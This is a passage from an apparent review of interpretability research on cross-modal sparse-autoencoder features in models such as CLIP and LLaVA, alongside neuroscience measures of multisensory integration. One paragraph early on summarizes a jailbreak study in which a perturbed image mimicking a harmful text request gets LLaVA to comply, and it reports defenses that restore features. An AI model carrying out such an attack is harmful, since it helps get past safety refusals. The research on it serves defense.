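| Text-dominant | 554 | 76.0%, 75.6% | 68.3%, 69.3% |
| Cross-modal | 44 | 76.9%, 77.3% | 71.2%, 71.0% |

As expected, deleting image-dominant features hurt image classification more than deleting random ones did, and likewise for text. But the differences are only 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points. The paper reports a standard deviation between runs of less than 3 percent of the accuracy, which could be as much as 2 points, so these differences might be noise.

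The counts are also puzzling. Only 44 of this model's 1,024 features are cross-modal, so the other 96 percent would have to lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. That is possible only if nearly all of them lie just beyond that cutoff, at a typical distance of no more than 1.02 standard deviations from the mean. Perhaps Yan and colleagues used a different cutoff for this model.

A test on harmful requests showed larger differences between the groups of features. The researchers altered a harmless scenery image until CLIP's embedding of it resembled that of a picture of a written harmful request, then gave the image to LLaVA along with the request. The attack worked 73 percent of the time. They then tried to undo the alteration by moving only some of the features back toward those of a benign image. The attack's success rate fell to 25 percent when they used text-dominant features,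 35 percent with cross-modal ones, 54 percent with random ones and 63 percent with image-dominant ones. This is better evidence that the groups carry different information, but it doesn't show that any cross-modal feature stands for one concept.

The paper's measure of coherence can't show that a feature stands for the same concept in both modalities either. It takes the 20 images and the 20 captions that activate each feature most, and compares the images only with each other and the captions only with each other, using a separate encoder for each set. A feature would score well if its images all showed beaches and its captions all described holidays. In plain CLIP, the group labels did not predict coherence even within a modality, since the images for image-dominant features were slightly less alike than the images for text-dominant ones.

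The paper shows the top examples for two randomly chosen cross-modal features. In both images and captions, one is active for people doing things, such as cricketers training, and the other for outdoor scenery. These look like real matches, though broad ones. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human study to validate their measures.

### Correlated units without paired training

CLIP learns from matching pairs of images and text, so some of its features unsurprisingly respond to both the image and the text in a pair. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same could happen in a network that never learns which image goes with which text. Their network processes images and text in turn through shared layers and is trained to predict the next piece of whichever it is processing.

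They tested individual units of the network, not sparse-autoencoder latents, on 690 clips from television shows, each paired with the words spoken in it. For each unit, they correlated its activation for the video with its activation for the words. Several units had correlations well above the highest in an untrained network, and the correlations rose during training.

An untrained network is a good baseline because it has the same shared layers, so it shows how much correlation the architecture and inputs produce without training. Taking the highest value from that network also accounts for the chance correlations that a few of its many units will have.

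A strong correlation doesn't rule out co-occurrence, however. A unit could respond to both the set of a show and the names of its characters, and so correlate strongly across modalities without matching any single concept. As one clue against this, Gupta and colleagues report that most units had weaker correlations on clips labeled sarcastic, where words and facial expressions tend to conflict. There is no obvious reason for the correlation to weaken on those clips if a unit tracked only the show, unless some shows or characters are more sarcastic than others. Testing that requires controls for what tends to appear together.

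### Latents trained on text that respond to images

A sparse autoencoder trained only on text provides a different kind of evidence, because its directions were learned without images. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. *Line of Sight* (2025) recounts that the autoencoder revealed a multimodal representation despite being trained only on text. The latent became a standard illustration of a concept shared across modalities, but one example is little evidence of how common such matches are.

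Chen, Gallifant and colleagues later examined many more latents in open models. In a post on the Alignment Forum, they took autoencoders trained on the text activations of Google's language model Gemma and applied them to the image positions of a LLaVA model built on Gemma. They used 100 small photographs from each of 100 classes and looked up the existing text-based description of each latent that stood out.

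| Photographs | Layer | Description of the latent | Images that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment | 30 of 100 |
| Dolphins | 10 | Underwater animals and marine research | 88 of 100 |
| Dolphins | 12 | Oceanic fauna and their habitats | 77 of 100 |
| Clouds | 12 | Divine creation and celestial glory | 92 of 100 |
| Clouds | 12 | Cloud computing and infrastructure | 89 of 100 |

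Chen and colleagues had removed any latent that appeared for more than 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs. The cloud-computing latent can therefore have appeared for at most 911 of the 9,900 photographs of other things, or about 9 percent, so it responds selectively to clouds. But a photograph of the sky has nothing to do with servers, so either the description is too narrow and the latent is active for clouds of every kind, or the model has linked the photograph to the word "cloud", which then activates latents for both of its meanings. In the second case, the latent matches a word rather than a concept.

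*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also found that text-trained latents help to classify images in PaliGemma 2, but called the finding preliminary. The model received some text along with each image, so the text may account for part of the result.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, ran a cleaner test. They connected CLIP's image encoder to a version of Gemma 2 and trained only the linear adapter between them. Because the language model was unchanged, any text-trained latent that was active for an image used a direction the model already had for text.

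They made three measurements at each of the model's 26 layers: how well the text-trained autoencoder could rebuild the image activations, how many latents it needed, and whether the latents' descriptions matched the image. To check the descriptions, they discarded latents active for more than 5 percent of the images, took the three strongest remaining, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image. All three measurements levelled off around layer 18. At earlier layers, the autoencoder rebuilt the image activations poorly, which may explain why dolphins seemed to activate a latent for recipes at layer 0 of the LLaVA model.

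GPT-4o needed only one good description out of three to find a match, so some matches could be luck. Venhoff and colleagues compared the results with text versions of the same examples, which shows how well the method works on text. Giving GPT-4o the descriptions from a different image would show how often it finds a match by chance.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the approach to more combinations of image encoder and language model. With CLIP as the image encoder, about five latents were active per image on average, compared with eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2. So the number of text concepts an image appears to activate depends partly on the encoder.

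An autoencoder trained only on text activations has no separate latent for a visual property without a counterpart in text, so it can't capture everything a model represents about images. *Line of Sight* therefore trains its autoencoders on a mixture of image and text activations from 1.2 million captioned images.

These experiments also can't show that a latent combines the two modalities. In Venhoff and colleagues' model, a text-trained latent that is active over the image is good evidence that the model matches the picture to something it learned from text. But the image comes before the question in the input, so the latent's activity over the image can't depend on the question.

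## How sparse autoencoders split or merge cross-modal concepts

The scores for shared features evaluate whatever latents the autoencoder has learned. Its training can split one concept into an image latent and a text latent, or merge two different concepts into one latent that looks shared. In both cases, a score can be accurate for the latent and still mislead a researcher about the model.

### Latents that are active in only one modality

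Using COCO, a set of captioned photographs, Papadimitriou and colleagues found widespread splitting in four models: CLIP, the similar dual encoders SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learned by predicting the next piece of its input. In all four, the latents' modality scores clustered near 0 and 1, with some around ½. When the researchers weighted each latent by its average activation, the group around ½ almost disappeared. The latents responsible for nearly all of the reconstruction are therefore active for images only or for text only.

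To test whether these latents simply mark the modality, the researchers used each decoder direction as a classifier, projecting every embedding onto it and guessing "image" or "text" from the result. A direction that marks the modality should classify almost every embedding correctly, and one unrelated to modality should classify about half correctly. Many of the most active latents had directions that classified almost every embedding correctly. But a substantial number of directions, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, even though most latents were active in only one modality.

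Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the step that sets most latents to zero. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that projections onto a latent's direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.02 for images and −0.02 for captions. The sign of the projection then identifies the modality correctly only 58 percent of the time. But a latent is active only for inputs in the tail of the curve, where a small shift has a much larger effect on the ratio of images to captions. If the step zeroes projections of 0.3 or less, the latent is active for about 256 of every 100,000 images and 69 of every 100,000 captions, which gives a modality score of 0.79.

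With TopK, the cutoff also depends on how strongly other latents activate. If they activate more strongly on captions, a caption might need a projection of 0.4 to activate this latent. Only about one caption in 100,000 would reach that, and the latent's score would rise to 0.99. Every balance score would then class it as an image latent, although its direction is almost neutral between the two modalities.

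The paper illustrates this mechanism with a diagram. To check for it in a particular latent, a researcher can compare the latent's pre-activations across captions. If they reach 0.35 on captions about dogs but stay near zero on others, the direction also responds to dogs in text, and the selection step hides that response.

A split could also be an accident of one training run. That is unlikely, at least for SigLIP2, because its most used latents were very similar across repeated runs (0.92, against 0.16 over all latents). Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data across seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. The mixture changed how many latents served each modality, but the most active latents stayed much the same. Those latents stand for common things such as "red" or "two women", while latents for rarer things such as yaks were less reproducible.

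The split among heavily used latents is therefore not due to chance, but it may not be a property of the model. All these runs used the same loss and the same kind of selection step, and a bias in either would also recur in every run.

### Two directions for one concept

Lee and colleagues derive a bias of this kind from the reconstruction loss. They write an image embedding as x = Σ zᵢφᵢ and its caption's embedding as y = Σ zᵢψᵢ. The strength zᵢ of each concept is the same in both, but its image direction φᵢ and its text direction ψᵢ may differ. With n concepts there are 2n directions to recover. They then work out the best decoder directions for an autoencoder with m latents, in the limit where concepts are so rare that an input almost never contains two:

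- If m is at least 2n, every image direction and every text direction gets its own latent.
- If m is less than 2n, some directions have to share a latent, and the best arrangement groups directions that one decoder direction can approximate well.

Whether a sparse autoencoder splits or merges concepts across modalities depends on the angle between their directions and on how strong each concept is when present, not on what the concepts mean.

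The baseball latents have a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, so the dot product of their directions is 0.58. The best single replacement for two directions with dot product ρ lies halfway between them and loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length of each. A shared baseball latent would therefore lose 21 percent of the baseball component in both images and text, whereas two latents lose nothing. With enough latents, training on reconstruction thus favours the split. A researcher who looks for one latent that is active for baseball in both modalities won't find it and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't connect baseball images with baseball text.

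Too few latents cause the opposite error, merging separate directions. Suppose a model has an image direction and a text direction for each of two concepts, beaches and holidays, but the autoencoder has only three latents for these four directions. If all four are equally strong, merging two of them adds 1 − ρ to the loss, where ρ is the dot product of the two merged directions.

| Directions merged | Dot product | Added loss | Resulting latent |
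|---|---|---|---|
| Beach in images, beach in text | 0.58 | 0.42 | A genuine shared feature |
| Beach in images, holiday in text | 0.70 | 0.30 | Looks shared, but mixes two concepts |
| Beach in text, holiday in text | 0.50 | 0.50 | Text only, and mixes two concepts |

A sparse autoencoder can minimize its training loss by merging beach photographs and holiday captions into one latent. This latent is a false positive for cross-modal integration because it is active in both modalities and may have a high correlation on matching pairs, but doesn't represent a single concept.

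Both errors can occur in the same autoencoder. If m is only a little below 2n, the closest directions merge and the other concepts stay split. Nobody knows n for a real model, and latents that never activate make the effective m smaller than the nominal m. We therefore can't tell from an autoencoder's size which error to expect.

All this matters only if image and text directions differ. Lee and colleagues tested this in four dual encoders, using their separate image and text autoencoders to compare the directions of latents that were active on the same pairs. More strongly correlated latents were closer together, but the distances stayed clearly above zero even for correlations of 0.8 or more. For example, the image and text latents for policemen were 0.50 apart.

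Some of that distance may be noise, since two autoencoders can learn different directions for the same concept even within one modality. A good control is to train two image autoencoders from different random starting points and measure the distance between their baseball directions. If that distance were also near 0.4, the baseball pair would not be evidence of a difference between images and text.

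They also prove that if an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, a modality gap requires at least one concept to have two directions. Otherwise, x and y would be identical and there would be no gap. But real photographs have properties that captions leave out, such as clumsy cropping. If the model represents those properties separately, they could produce the gap even if every shared concept has a single direction.

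### An autoencoder trained to align the modalities

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that shared concepts have one direction and that the modality gap comes from directions specific to one modality. They assume that a shared concept has equal energy in both modalities, and they train an autoencoder to favour such concepts. They compute the cosine similarity between the activations for each image and its caption, then subtract a small multiple of the average similarity from the loss so that training rewards agreement.

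Equal energy is not enough to satisfy this penalty, which counts only activity on both sides of the same image-caption pair. A latent that was equally active for dogs in photographs and for the weather in captions would satisfy the assumption but gain little from the penalty. The results therefore test the effect of rewarding co-activation more than they test the assumption.

The autoencoder also selects its latents by matching pursuit, whereas TopK chooses them all at once. Matching pursuit finds the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts that part, and repeats this on the remainder, 20 times in the experiments. For the input (0.9, 0.4) and the directions (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1), the pre-activations are 0.90, 0.98 and 0.40. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two directions, which are nearly parallel, and returns (1.84, 0.27), whose first coordinate is about twice the input's.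 Matching pursuit subtracts 0.98 times (0.96, 0.28), which leaves (−0.04, 0.13), and then 0.13 times (0, 1), which leaves (−0.04, 0).

Training a TopK autoencoder pushes its directions apart, which helps it avoid such errors. Matching pursuit works without this separation, so its directions can be nearly parallel. That probably makes it easier for matching pursuit to represent one concept with an image latent and a text latent.

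The researchers tested the penalty on two artificial datasets for which they knew the true directions and activations. Both datasets had similarity statistics like CLIP's. In one, each shared concept had clearly different image and text directions, with a similarity only 0.1 higher than that of the average matching pair of embeddings. In the other, the two directions were practically identical. The researchers measured how far the learned directions were from the true ones and how well the learned activations agreed with the true activations.

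| True structure | Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different directions | Distance from true directions (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.185 |
| Different directions | Agreement with true activations (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Same direction | Distance from true directions | 0.396 | 0.184 |
| Same direction | Agreement with true activations | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The penalty did no harm when the concepts really had separate directions. When they had one direction, the ordinary autoencoder learned spurious single-modality latents. The penalty prevented much of this, although an agreement of 0.52 is still far from full recovery. The autoencoder explained at least 99 percent of the variance in every case, so nobody could have detected the failure from the reconstruction.

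Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their ordinary shared autoencoder recovered artificial concepts well when those concepts had identical directions in both modalities. One likely reason is that their data contained only shared concepts, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues added a strong image-only or text-only component to every embedding. The selection methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the contrasting results.

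### How large the gain is on real models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both versions on a million embeddings from each of six dual encoders. Their main measure, ρ, is the total bridge score of latent pairs that include at least one bimodal latent (one active in both modalities), divided by the total for pairs of unimodal latents. A ρ of 4 means that pairs with a bimodal latent account for four fifths of the alignment between images and captions.

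The paper states that the penalty raises ρ by more than an order of magnitude across models. Its own results show that for only one model of the six:

| Model | ρ, no penalty | ρ, penalty | Increase | Alignment involving bimodal latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.327 | 4.232 | 12.9-fold | 25% → 81% |
| CLIP-L | 1.566 | 4.086 | 2.6-fold | 61% → 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 4.072 | 16.02 | 3.9-fold | 80% → 94% |
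| OpenCLIP-L | 8.737 | 16.58 | 1.9-fold | 90% → 94% |
| SigLIP | 1.370 | 2.182 | 1.6-fold | 58% → 69% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.713 | 1.475 | 2.1-fold | 42% → 60% |

The percentages, calculated as ρ/(1 + ρ), also qualify the paper's claim that bimodal latents account for all of the alignment. With the penalty applied, bimodal latents contribute to most of the alignment in every model, but about 40 percent of SigLIP2's alignment still comes from pairs of one image latent and one text latent.

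The large gain for CLIP partly reflects a weak starting point. The ordinary version, which also used matching pursuit, had a ρ of 0.33, the lowest of the five unaligned designs tested on CLIP. A plain TopK autoencoder of the same size reached 1.98, about half the aligned version's score. When the researchers used eight times as many latents and let 50 be active at once, a plain BatchTopK autoencoder scored 2.71 and the aligned one 2.69. But the aligned version reconstructed the embeddings better than either TopK design, with half the error in the larger setting.

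In a more informative ablation, the researchers deleted all unimodal latents from the reconstructed embeddings and measured how much this reduced the accuracy of matching images to captions, and captions to images, among 256 pairs. With the penalty, the share of correct first choices fell by 12.5 percentage points for CLIP and by at most 2.1 points for each of the other five models. Without the penalty, it fell by 22.4 points for CLIP and by at most 3.9 for the others. In most of these models, then, bimodal latents are enough to match images to captions, even when the autoencoder isn't trained to align them.

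The deletion also nearly closed the modality gap, whereas shifting the images and captions to a common average left the two groups clearly separate. This difference supports the view that unimodal latents account for the gap.

### Why the two results disagree

Papadimitriou and colleagues found almost everything in unimodal latents, while Dhimoïla and colleagues found most latents to be bimodal. These results differ partly because a few latents can dominate an average. In the aligned autoencoders, a handful of unimodal latents had very high energy. Their directions were nearly parallel (average cosine similarity above 0.9), no two were ever active at once, and between them they were active for about half of all inputs. In effect, they add a constant to almost every embedding of one modality. These latents count heavily in a histogram weighted by activation, although they may carry no information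 about what a picture shows.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the histogram that counted every latent once also peaked at 0 and 1. The two groups used different selection methods and data. Dhimoïla and colleagues also count a generous range of scores as bimodal, which adds to the difference.

Using ρ to evaluate the penalty also risks circularity, because the penalty favors latents that are active on both halves of a matching pair, and ρ measures how much of the alignment involves latents that are active in both modalities. A higher ρ after training with the penalty therefore mostly shows that the training worked. The researchers also chose the strongest penalty that kept the loss of explained variance below 0.05, which pushes the result as far toward alignment as that limit allows.

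The synthetic test partly addresses this worry by showing that a penalty of suitable strength can avoid creating shared latents where the data have none. It can't show whether CLIP resembles the dataset with one direction per concept or the one with two. It also leaves out intermediate cases, which may include the baseball pair. Lee and colleagues tested one such case, with image and text directions 0.5 apart, and found that a stronger penalty improved alignment but made the autoencoder worse at recovering the true directions.

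The original model performs the task of finding the right caption independently of the penalty, so the small losses in the ablation are evidence that bimodal latents hold most of the information the task needs. They aren't evidence that each bimodal latent represents one concept, because a latent that merged beach photographs with holiday captions would also help to match such pairs.

Too strong a penalty produces false positives. On CLIP, the penalty had almost no effect below a weight of 0.0001, but above 0.001 some latents were active for every input. Such a latent makes any image's activations resemble any caption's, and it would pass every test of balance even though it carries no information.

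### Turning a split dictionary into a shared one

Kaushik and colleagues prove that the embeddings themselves don't rule out a shared description, even if the ordinary loss favours splitting. They start from a completely split dictionary, in which no latent is ever active in both modalities, and assume that it rebuilds n matching pairs exactly with at most K active latents per embedding. If every image is positively similar to its caption, they can construct another dictionary that rebuilds the same embeddings with at most K + 1 active latents each. In this dictionary, each image shares at least one latent with its caption.

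The proof rests on the fact that the similarity of an image and its caption is a sum over pairs of latents. If the sum is positive, at least one image latent and one text latent must have directions with a positive dot product. The text direction then consists of a part along the image direction and a part at right angles to it. For the baseball pair,

d_text = 0.58 · d_image + 0.81 · r

where r is a new direction of length 1. A caption that activated the text latent at 0.5 now activates the image latent at 0.29 and the new latent at 0.41. The reconstruction is exactly the same, but the former image latent has become active in both modalities.

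So the same embeddings can support a verdict of "unimodal" or "shared", depending on the dictionary. However, the proof doesn't show that the new dictionary is closer to how the model works. The new dictionary may need one extra latent for every pair in the data, so a guarantee for 100,000 pairs could require 100,000 more latents, whereas the autoencoders in the paper's main CLIP experiments have 8,192. The construction also works on any two latents whose directions are similar enough, so it could merge a latent for beaches in images with one for holidays in text, which a researcher should avoid.

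To find shared dictionaries of a practical size, Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse term to the loss:

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

Here zᵢ and wᵢ are latent i's activations for the image and its caption. If the image and caption each activate a different latent at strength 1, the term is 1 + 1 = 2. If they activate the same latent, it is √2, or about 1.41, so training favors sharing latents. The method also masks the same random subset of latents for both the image and its caption during training, so both must use the same remaining latents. Before encoding, it subtracts a separate learned constant from each modality, which can remove some of the modality gap.

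On CLIP embeddings of COCO, adding the group-sparse term raised the number of latents active in both modalities from 5,364 to 6,987 of 8,192. With masking as well, the number was 6,909. The starting count is surprisingly high given the sharp split that Papadimitriou and colleagues report for the same dataset, but a latent counted as active in a modality if it responded to at least one of 10,000 examples. With a threshold this low, the counts are weak evidence of whether a latent usually responds to both.

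### Matching latents after training

Lee and colleagues avoid the choice between splitting and merging by keeping their image and text autoencoders separate and matching the latents afterwards. They choose the one-to-one matching between image latents and text latents that has the highest total correlation. The matching only renumbers the text latents, so it doesn't change their directions.

They compared this with both training penalties on CLIP, at the same total size. The table gives the reconstruction error on COCO and how often an image's activations identified the right caption there and the right class in ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs.

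| Autoencoder | Error | Right caption | Right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no penalty | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, alignment penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse term | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate, before matching | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, after matching | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching afterwards more than doubled the best retrieval result without worsening reconstruction. The group-sparse term did slightly better on ImageNet but raised the error by about a sixth. The alignment penalty appears to have made results worse, but they varied enough between runs that this could be chance. Lee and colleagues tested that penalty on TopK autoencoders, so the result doesn't show how it would work with matching pursuit.

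The two rows describe the same latents with the same directions, so the jump from 0.0 to 16.0 percent also shows that a shared latent number means little by itself. The matching equates correlation with shared meaning, however, so it would pair beaches with holidays. It also gives each image latent only one partner, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues found that one visual latent, such as the one for surfboards, can connect to a cluster of text latents.

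Other designs build structure into training. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* uses one autoencoder for both image patches and words in the fused model Qwen2.5-VL. Its training method groups nearby patches that attend to each other, then encourages each latent to activate in only one region and the patches in a region to share a few latents. This is meant to stop a latent for park benches from also activating on the grass. The added loss terms apply only to images, so they do not directly optimize agreement between image and text explanations, which improves slightly, by about 3 percent on average. The better overlap with image regions is more circular evidence, because the same grouping method defines the regions used for both training and scoring.

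*SAVERA* uses one sparse encoder for visual and text features, but notes that this alone doesn't guarantee that a latent means the same thing in both modalities. It therefore adds a training term that pushes the correlation between each latent's activations on images and on their captions toward 1. A high correlation in such a system is evidence that training succeeded, so finding out what a latent stands for requires a different test.

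### Checks for splitting and merging

Anyone who reports that a latent is shared, or that a model has no shared latent for a concept, can check how much the result depends on the autoencoder.

One check is to train sparse autoencoders of several sizes. If a latent for dogs in both modalities splits into an image latent and a text latent in a larger dictionary, and both still stand for dogs, the concept is shared but probably has two directions. If it splits into a latent for beach photographs and one for holiday captions, the smaller dictionary had merged two concepts. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that dictionary size has little effect, though one of their results fits more splitting in larger dictionaries. With 32 latents active at a time, ImageNet accuracy from an ordinary autoencoder's activations fell from 33.5 to 29.5 percent as the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 8,192 latents. With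 16 active, there was no clear trend. The number of active latents mattered more than dictionary size, so it is worth varying too.

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether the latent is reproducible. To claim that it is shared between modalities, the researcher should also compute the modality score or correlation in each run, because a direction near the cutoff could come back as shared in one run and image-only in the next. A latent for yaks that is shared in one run out of five supports only a claim about that run.

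The mixture of training data also needs to be varied. An autoencoder trained on five images for every caption is more likely to use its latents for visual detail, and may have too few left for text. Training autoencoders on several mixtures and scoring them all on the same balanced set of pairs separates this effect from that of changing the test data. If a latent is shared only when captions dominate the training data, the mixture partly explains the sharing.

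A researcher can train separate autoencoders for images and text, match their latents on one set of image-text pairs, and then measure the correlations on another. The second set is needed because searching thousands of latents will produce some high correlations by chance. If a concept's image and text latents correlate strongly on the second set but the joint autoencoder has no shared latent for it, the joint autoencoder probably split the concept. If a supposedly shared latent corresponds to an image latent and a text latent with different meanings, it probably merges two concepts. When a latent has no counterpart in the other modality, the pre-activations can still show whether its direction responds to the concept there but falls below the cutoff.

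## Comparing the response to combined input with the responses to its parts

A latent can score perfectly as a shared feature even if no one has measured its response to an image and a text presented together. In a fused model, researchers can measure this combined response, VA, but must choose what to compare it with. Neuroscientists compare a neuron's combined response with the larger of its two unimodal responses, their average or their sum. The same combined response can exceed one of these benchmarks and fall short of another.

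### Three benchmarks

The most widely used measure takes the larger response as its benchmark. It is the enhancement index:

100 × (VA − max(V, A)) / max(V, A)

If a neuron has V = 4, A = 3 and VA = 6, its index is 50 percent, because VA is 50 percent larger than 4, the larger unimodal response. In *Identifying and Quantifying Multisensory Integration*, Stevenson, Ghose and colleagues (2014) call a significantly positive index "response enhancement" and a significantly negative one "response depression".

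The additive criterion uses the sum instead:

100 × (VA − (V + A)) / (V + A)

For the same neuron, the sum V + A is 7, so the combined response is 14 percent below the sum. The neuron is therefore both enhanced and subadditive. The mean criterion requires only that VA exceed (V + A)/2, which is 3.5 here.

| Invented neuron | V | A | VA | Against the larger | Against the mean | Against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
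| Enhanced | 4 | 3 | 6 | +50% | +71% | −14% |
| Visual only | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0% | +100% | 0% |
| Follows the stronger input | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0% | +14% | −43% |
| Modulated by sound | 6 | 0 | 9 | +50% | +200% | +50% |
| In between | 8 | 2 | 6 | −25% | +20% | −40% |

The visual-only neuron easily passes the mean criterion even though sound has no effect on it, because its zero response to sound halves the average. The mean criterion is therefore not a valid test of integration in single neurons. Brain-imaging researchers have used it for signals pooled over many neurons, where the reasoning is different. The visual-only neuron is also perfectly additive, so an additive response is evidence of integration only if both inputs have an effect.

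The additive criterion counts any enhancement in a modulated neuron as superadditive, because one sense evokes no response on its own and the larger single-sense response equals the sum of the two. One sense evoked no response in 57 of the 84 blocks of recordings that Colonius and Diederich analysed. A high count of superadditive neurons may therefore partly reflect how many neurons respond to only one of the two senses when each is presented alone.

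The enhancement index has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the weaker response. If V = 4 and VA = 6, the index is 50 percent whether A is 0 or 4, but the combined response is 50 percent above the sum of the separate responses when A is 0 and 25 percent below it when A is 4. Stevenson and colleagues therefore use the enhancement index to establish that there is an interaction, and the additive comparison to learn more about what the neuron computes.

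### Does the response have to exceed the sum?

Superadditivity attracted attention because adding two separate contributions can't produce it. It also seemed to be specific to combinations of different senses. In *Multisensory versus unisensory integration*, Alvarado, Vaughan and colleagues (2007) compared responses in the superior colliculus to pairs of stimuli from different senses and pairs from the same sense. Pairs from different senses often produced superadditive responses, whereas pairs from the same sense mostly produced subadditive ones. Stanford's conference abstract, *Superadditivity*, describes the field's strong historical emphasis on superadditive responses.

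As a requirement, though, superadditivity would exclude some perfect integrators. Colonius and Diederich (2015), in *Measures of multisensory integration based on dependent probability summation*, point out that under some assumptions, adding the inputs is the optimal way to combine them. An invented example shows why. Suppose a neuron receives one visual and one auditory input. Each input fires an average of 1 impulse when nothing is there and 3 when something is, with independent, Poisson-distributed counts (the standard model for events that occur at random). Seeing n impulses on one input then multiplies the odds that something is there by

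3ⁿ · e⁻²

For both inputs together, the factor is 3 to the power of the total count, times e⁻⁴. It depends only on the total count, so a neuron that fires once for every incoming impulse passes on all the evidence in the two inputs. After subtracting spontaneous firing, V is 2, A is 2 and VA is 4. The enhancement index is 100 percent, but the response is exactly additive, so a researcher who required superadditivity would conclude that this neuron doesn't integrate.

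Colonius and Diederich add that a response above the larger part but below the sum can be mistaken for depression. The neuron with V = 4, A = 3 and VA = 6 could be misclassified this way, because its combined response is above 4 but below the sum of 7.

Optimal combination can also mean averaging. If sight and hearing each give an estimate of where something is, with error variances σ_V² and σ_A², the best combined estimate weights each by its reliability, the inverse of its variance:

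S = w_V · S_V + w_A · S_A, where w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_A²) and w_A = 1 − w_V

The variance of the combined estimate is σ_V²σ_A² / (σ_V² + σ_A²). If sight puts a bird 10 degrees to the right with a variance of 4, and hearing puts it at 16 degrees with a variance of 8, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The combined estimate is 12 degrees, with a variance of about 2.7. It lies between the two estimates but is more precise than either. Ghosh and Butler credit Ernst and Banks with showing in 2002 that adults combine cues in this statistically optimal way.

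The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that both cues come from one source. If the sound came from 90 degrees, the weighted average would be about 37 degrees, where there is probably no bird. Causal inference models deal with this by also estimating how likely the two signals are to share a source.

Some neurons may average their inputs in a similar way. Billock, Dougherty and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensory suppressive neurons can implement Bayesian-like nonlinearly weighted sensory combination*, analysed earlier recordings of 396 neurons in ferrets and cats that responded to two senses. Of these, 326 fired more for the combination than for the more effective single stimulus. The other 70 count as depressed on the enhancement index, but 56 of them responded to the combination at a level between their responses to the two single stimuli, like the last neuron in the table.

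For those 56, they compared the reliability-weighted formula with a simpler one that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed in 1926 for combining the two eyes. Applied to two senses, it is

VA = (V² + A²) / (V + A)

With V = 8 and A = 2, this gives 6.8. This weighted average fitted better in all three sets of recordings, though only marginally in the smallest. Any weighted average will fit fairly well here, because the researchers chose neurons whose combined response lay between the two single responses. If the neurons weighted their inputs by reliability, the combined response should vary no more than the steadier single response, but only 16 of the 56 neurons met that condition. These neurons may average, but there is little sign that averaging makes most of them more reliable.

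Some evidence also supports plain addition. Ghosh and Butler describe a 2023 study by Coen and colleagues, who trained mice to locate combined sights and sounds. An additive model accounted well for the animals' choices and their neural activity, and adding more complex interaction terms improved it little.

On other tasks, adding isn't enough. Suppose a light and a sound each come from the left or the right at random, and the animal has to report whether they come from the same side. Neither the light nor the sound alone gives any information about the answer. An animal that gave each light a score and each sound a score, added them, and answered "same" above some cutoff could get at most three of the four cases right. The two "same" cases together contain one left light, one right light, one left sound and one right sound, and so do the two "different" cases. Both pairs therefore have the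 same total score, so no cutoff can have both "same" cases above it and both "different" cases below it.

In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues designed a family of tasks to separate additive from nonadditive strategies for combining inputs. In the most extreme task, doing significantly better than chance requires combining the inputs nonadditively. They also removed units from trained networks and found that the relative importance of additive and superadditive units depended on whether the signals were dense or sparse.

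Whether to require superadditivity depends on what the latent is claimed to do. An additive response can't support the claim that a latent detects contradictions between a caption and its photograph. But a latent that integrates evidence for a dog from a blurred photograph and a vague caption might well respond additively, even if it does so effectively.

### A neuron that only follows the stronger input

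The max criterion is meant to exclude neurons that merely pass on whichever input is stronger, but it does so reliably only if the responses never vary. Suppose a neuron fires 2 or 6 impulses for a light, with equal chance, and likewise for a sound. The mean responses V and A are then both 4. When the light and the sound come together, the neuron gives the larger of the two responses on that presentation. If one is always high when the other is low, the larger is always 6. VA is therefore 6 and the enhancement index is 50 percent, although the neuron has not combined the two inputs. This effect is called probability summation.

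How large it is depends on how the two responses vary together:

| Responses to light and sound | Average of the larger | A VA of 6 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Always high or low together | 4 | +50% |
| Vary independently | 5 | +20% |
| One high whenever the other is low | 6 | 0% |

Nobody can look up which row applies, because V and A come from separate presentations. Colonius and Diederich use the last row as their benchmark, since it gives the highest average that a neuron could reach by following the stronger input. Writing this average as M, their index is

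100 × (VA − M) / M

To estimate M, a researcher sorts the responses to light in ascending order and the responses to sound in descending order, pairs them in that order, and averages the larger response from each pair. For example, if the sorted responses are 2, 2, 6, 6 to light and 6, 6, 2, 2 to sound, the larger response in every pair is 6, so the estimate of M is 6.

The idea comes from research on reaction times. People respond faster to a light and a sound together than to either alone, but that could be because the brain processes the two separately and responds to whichever it detects first. Suppose people respond within 200 milliseconds on 20 percent of trials with the light alone and on 15 percent with the sound alone. If processing is separate, they can respond that quickly on at most 35 percent of trials with both. A higher share is evidence that the senses combine.

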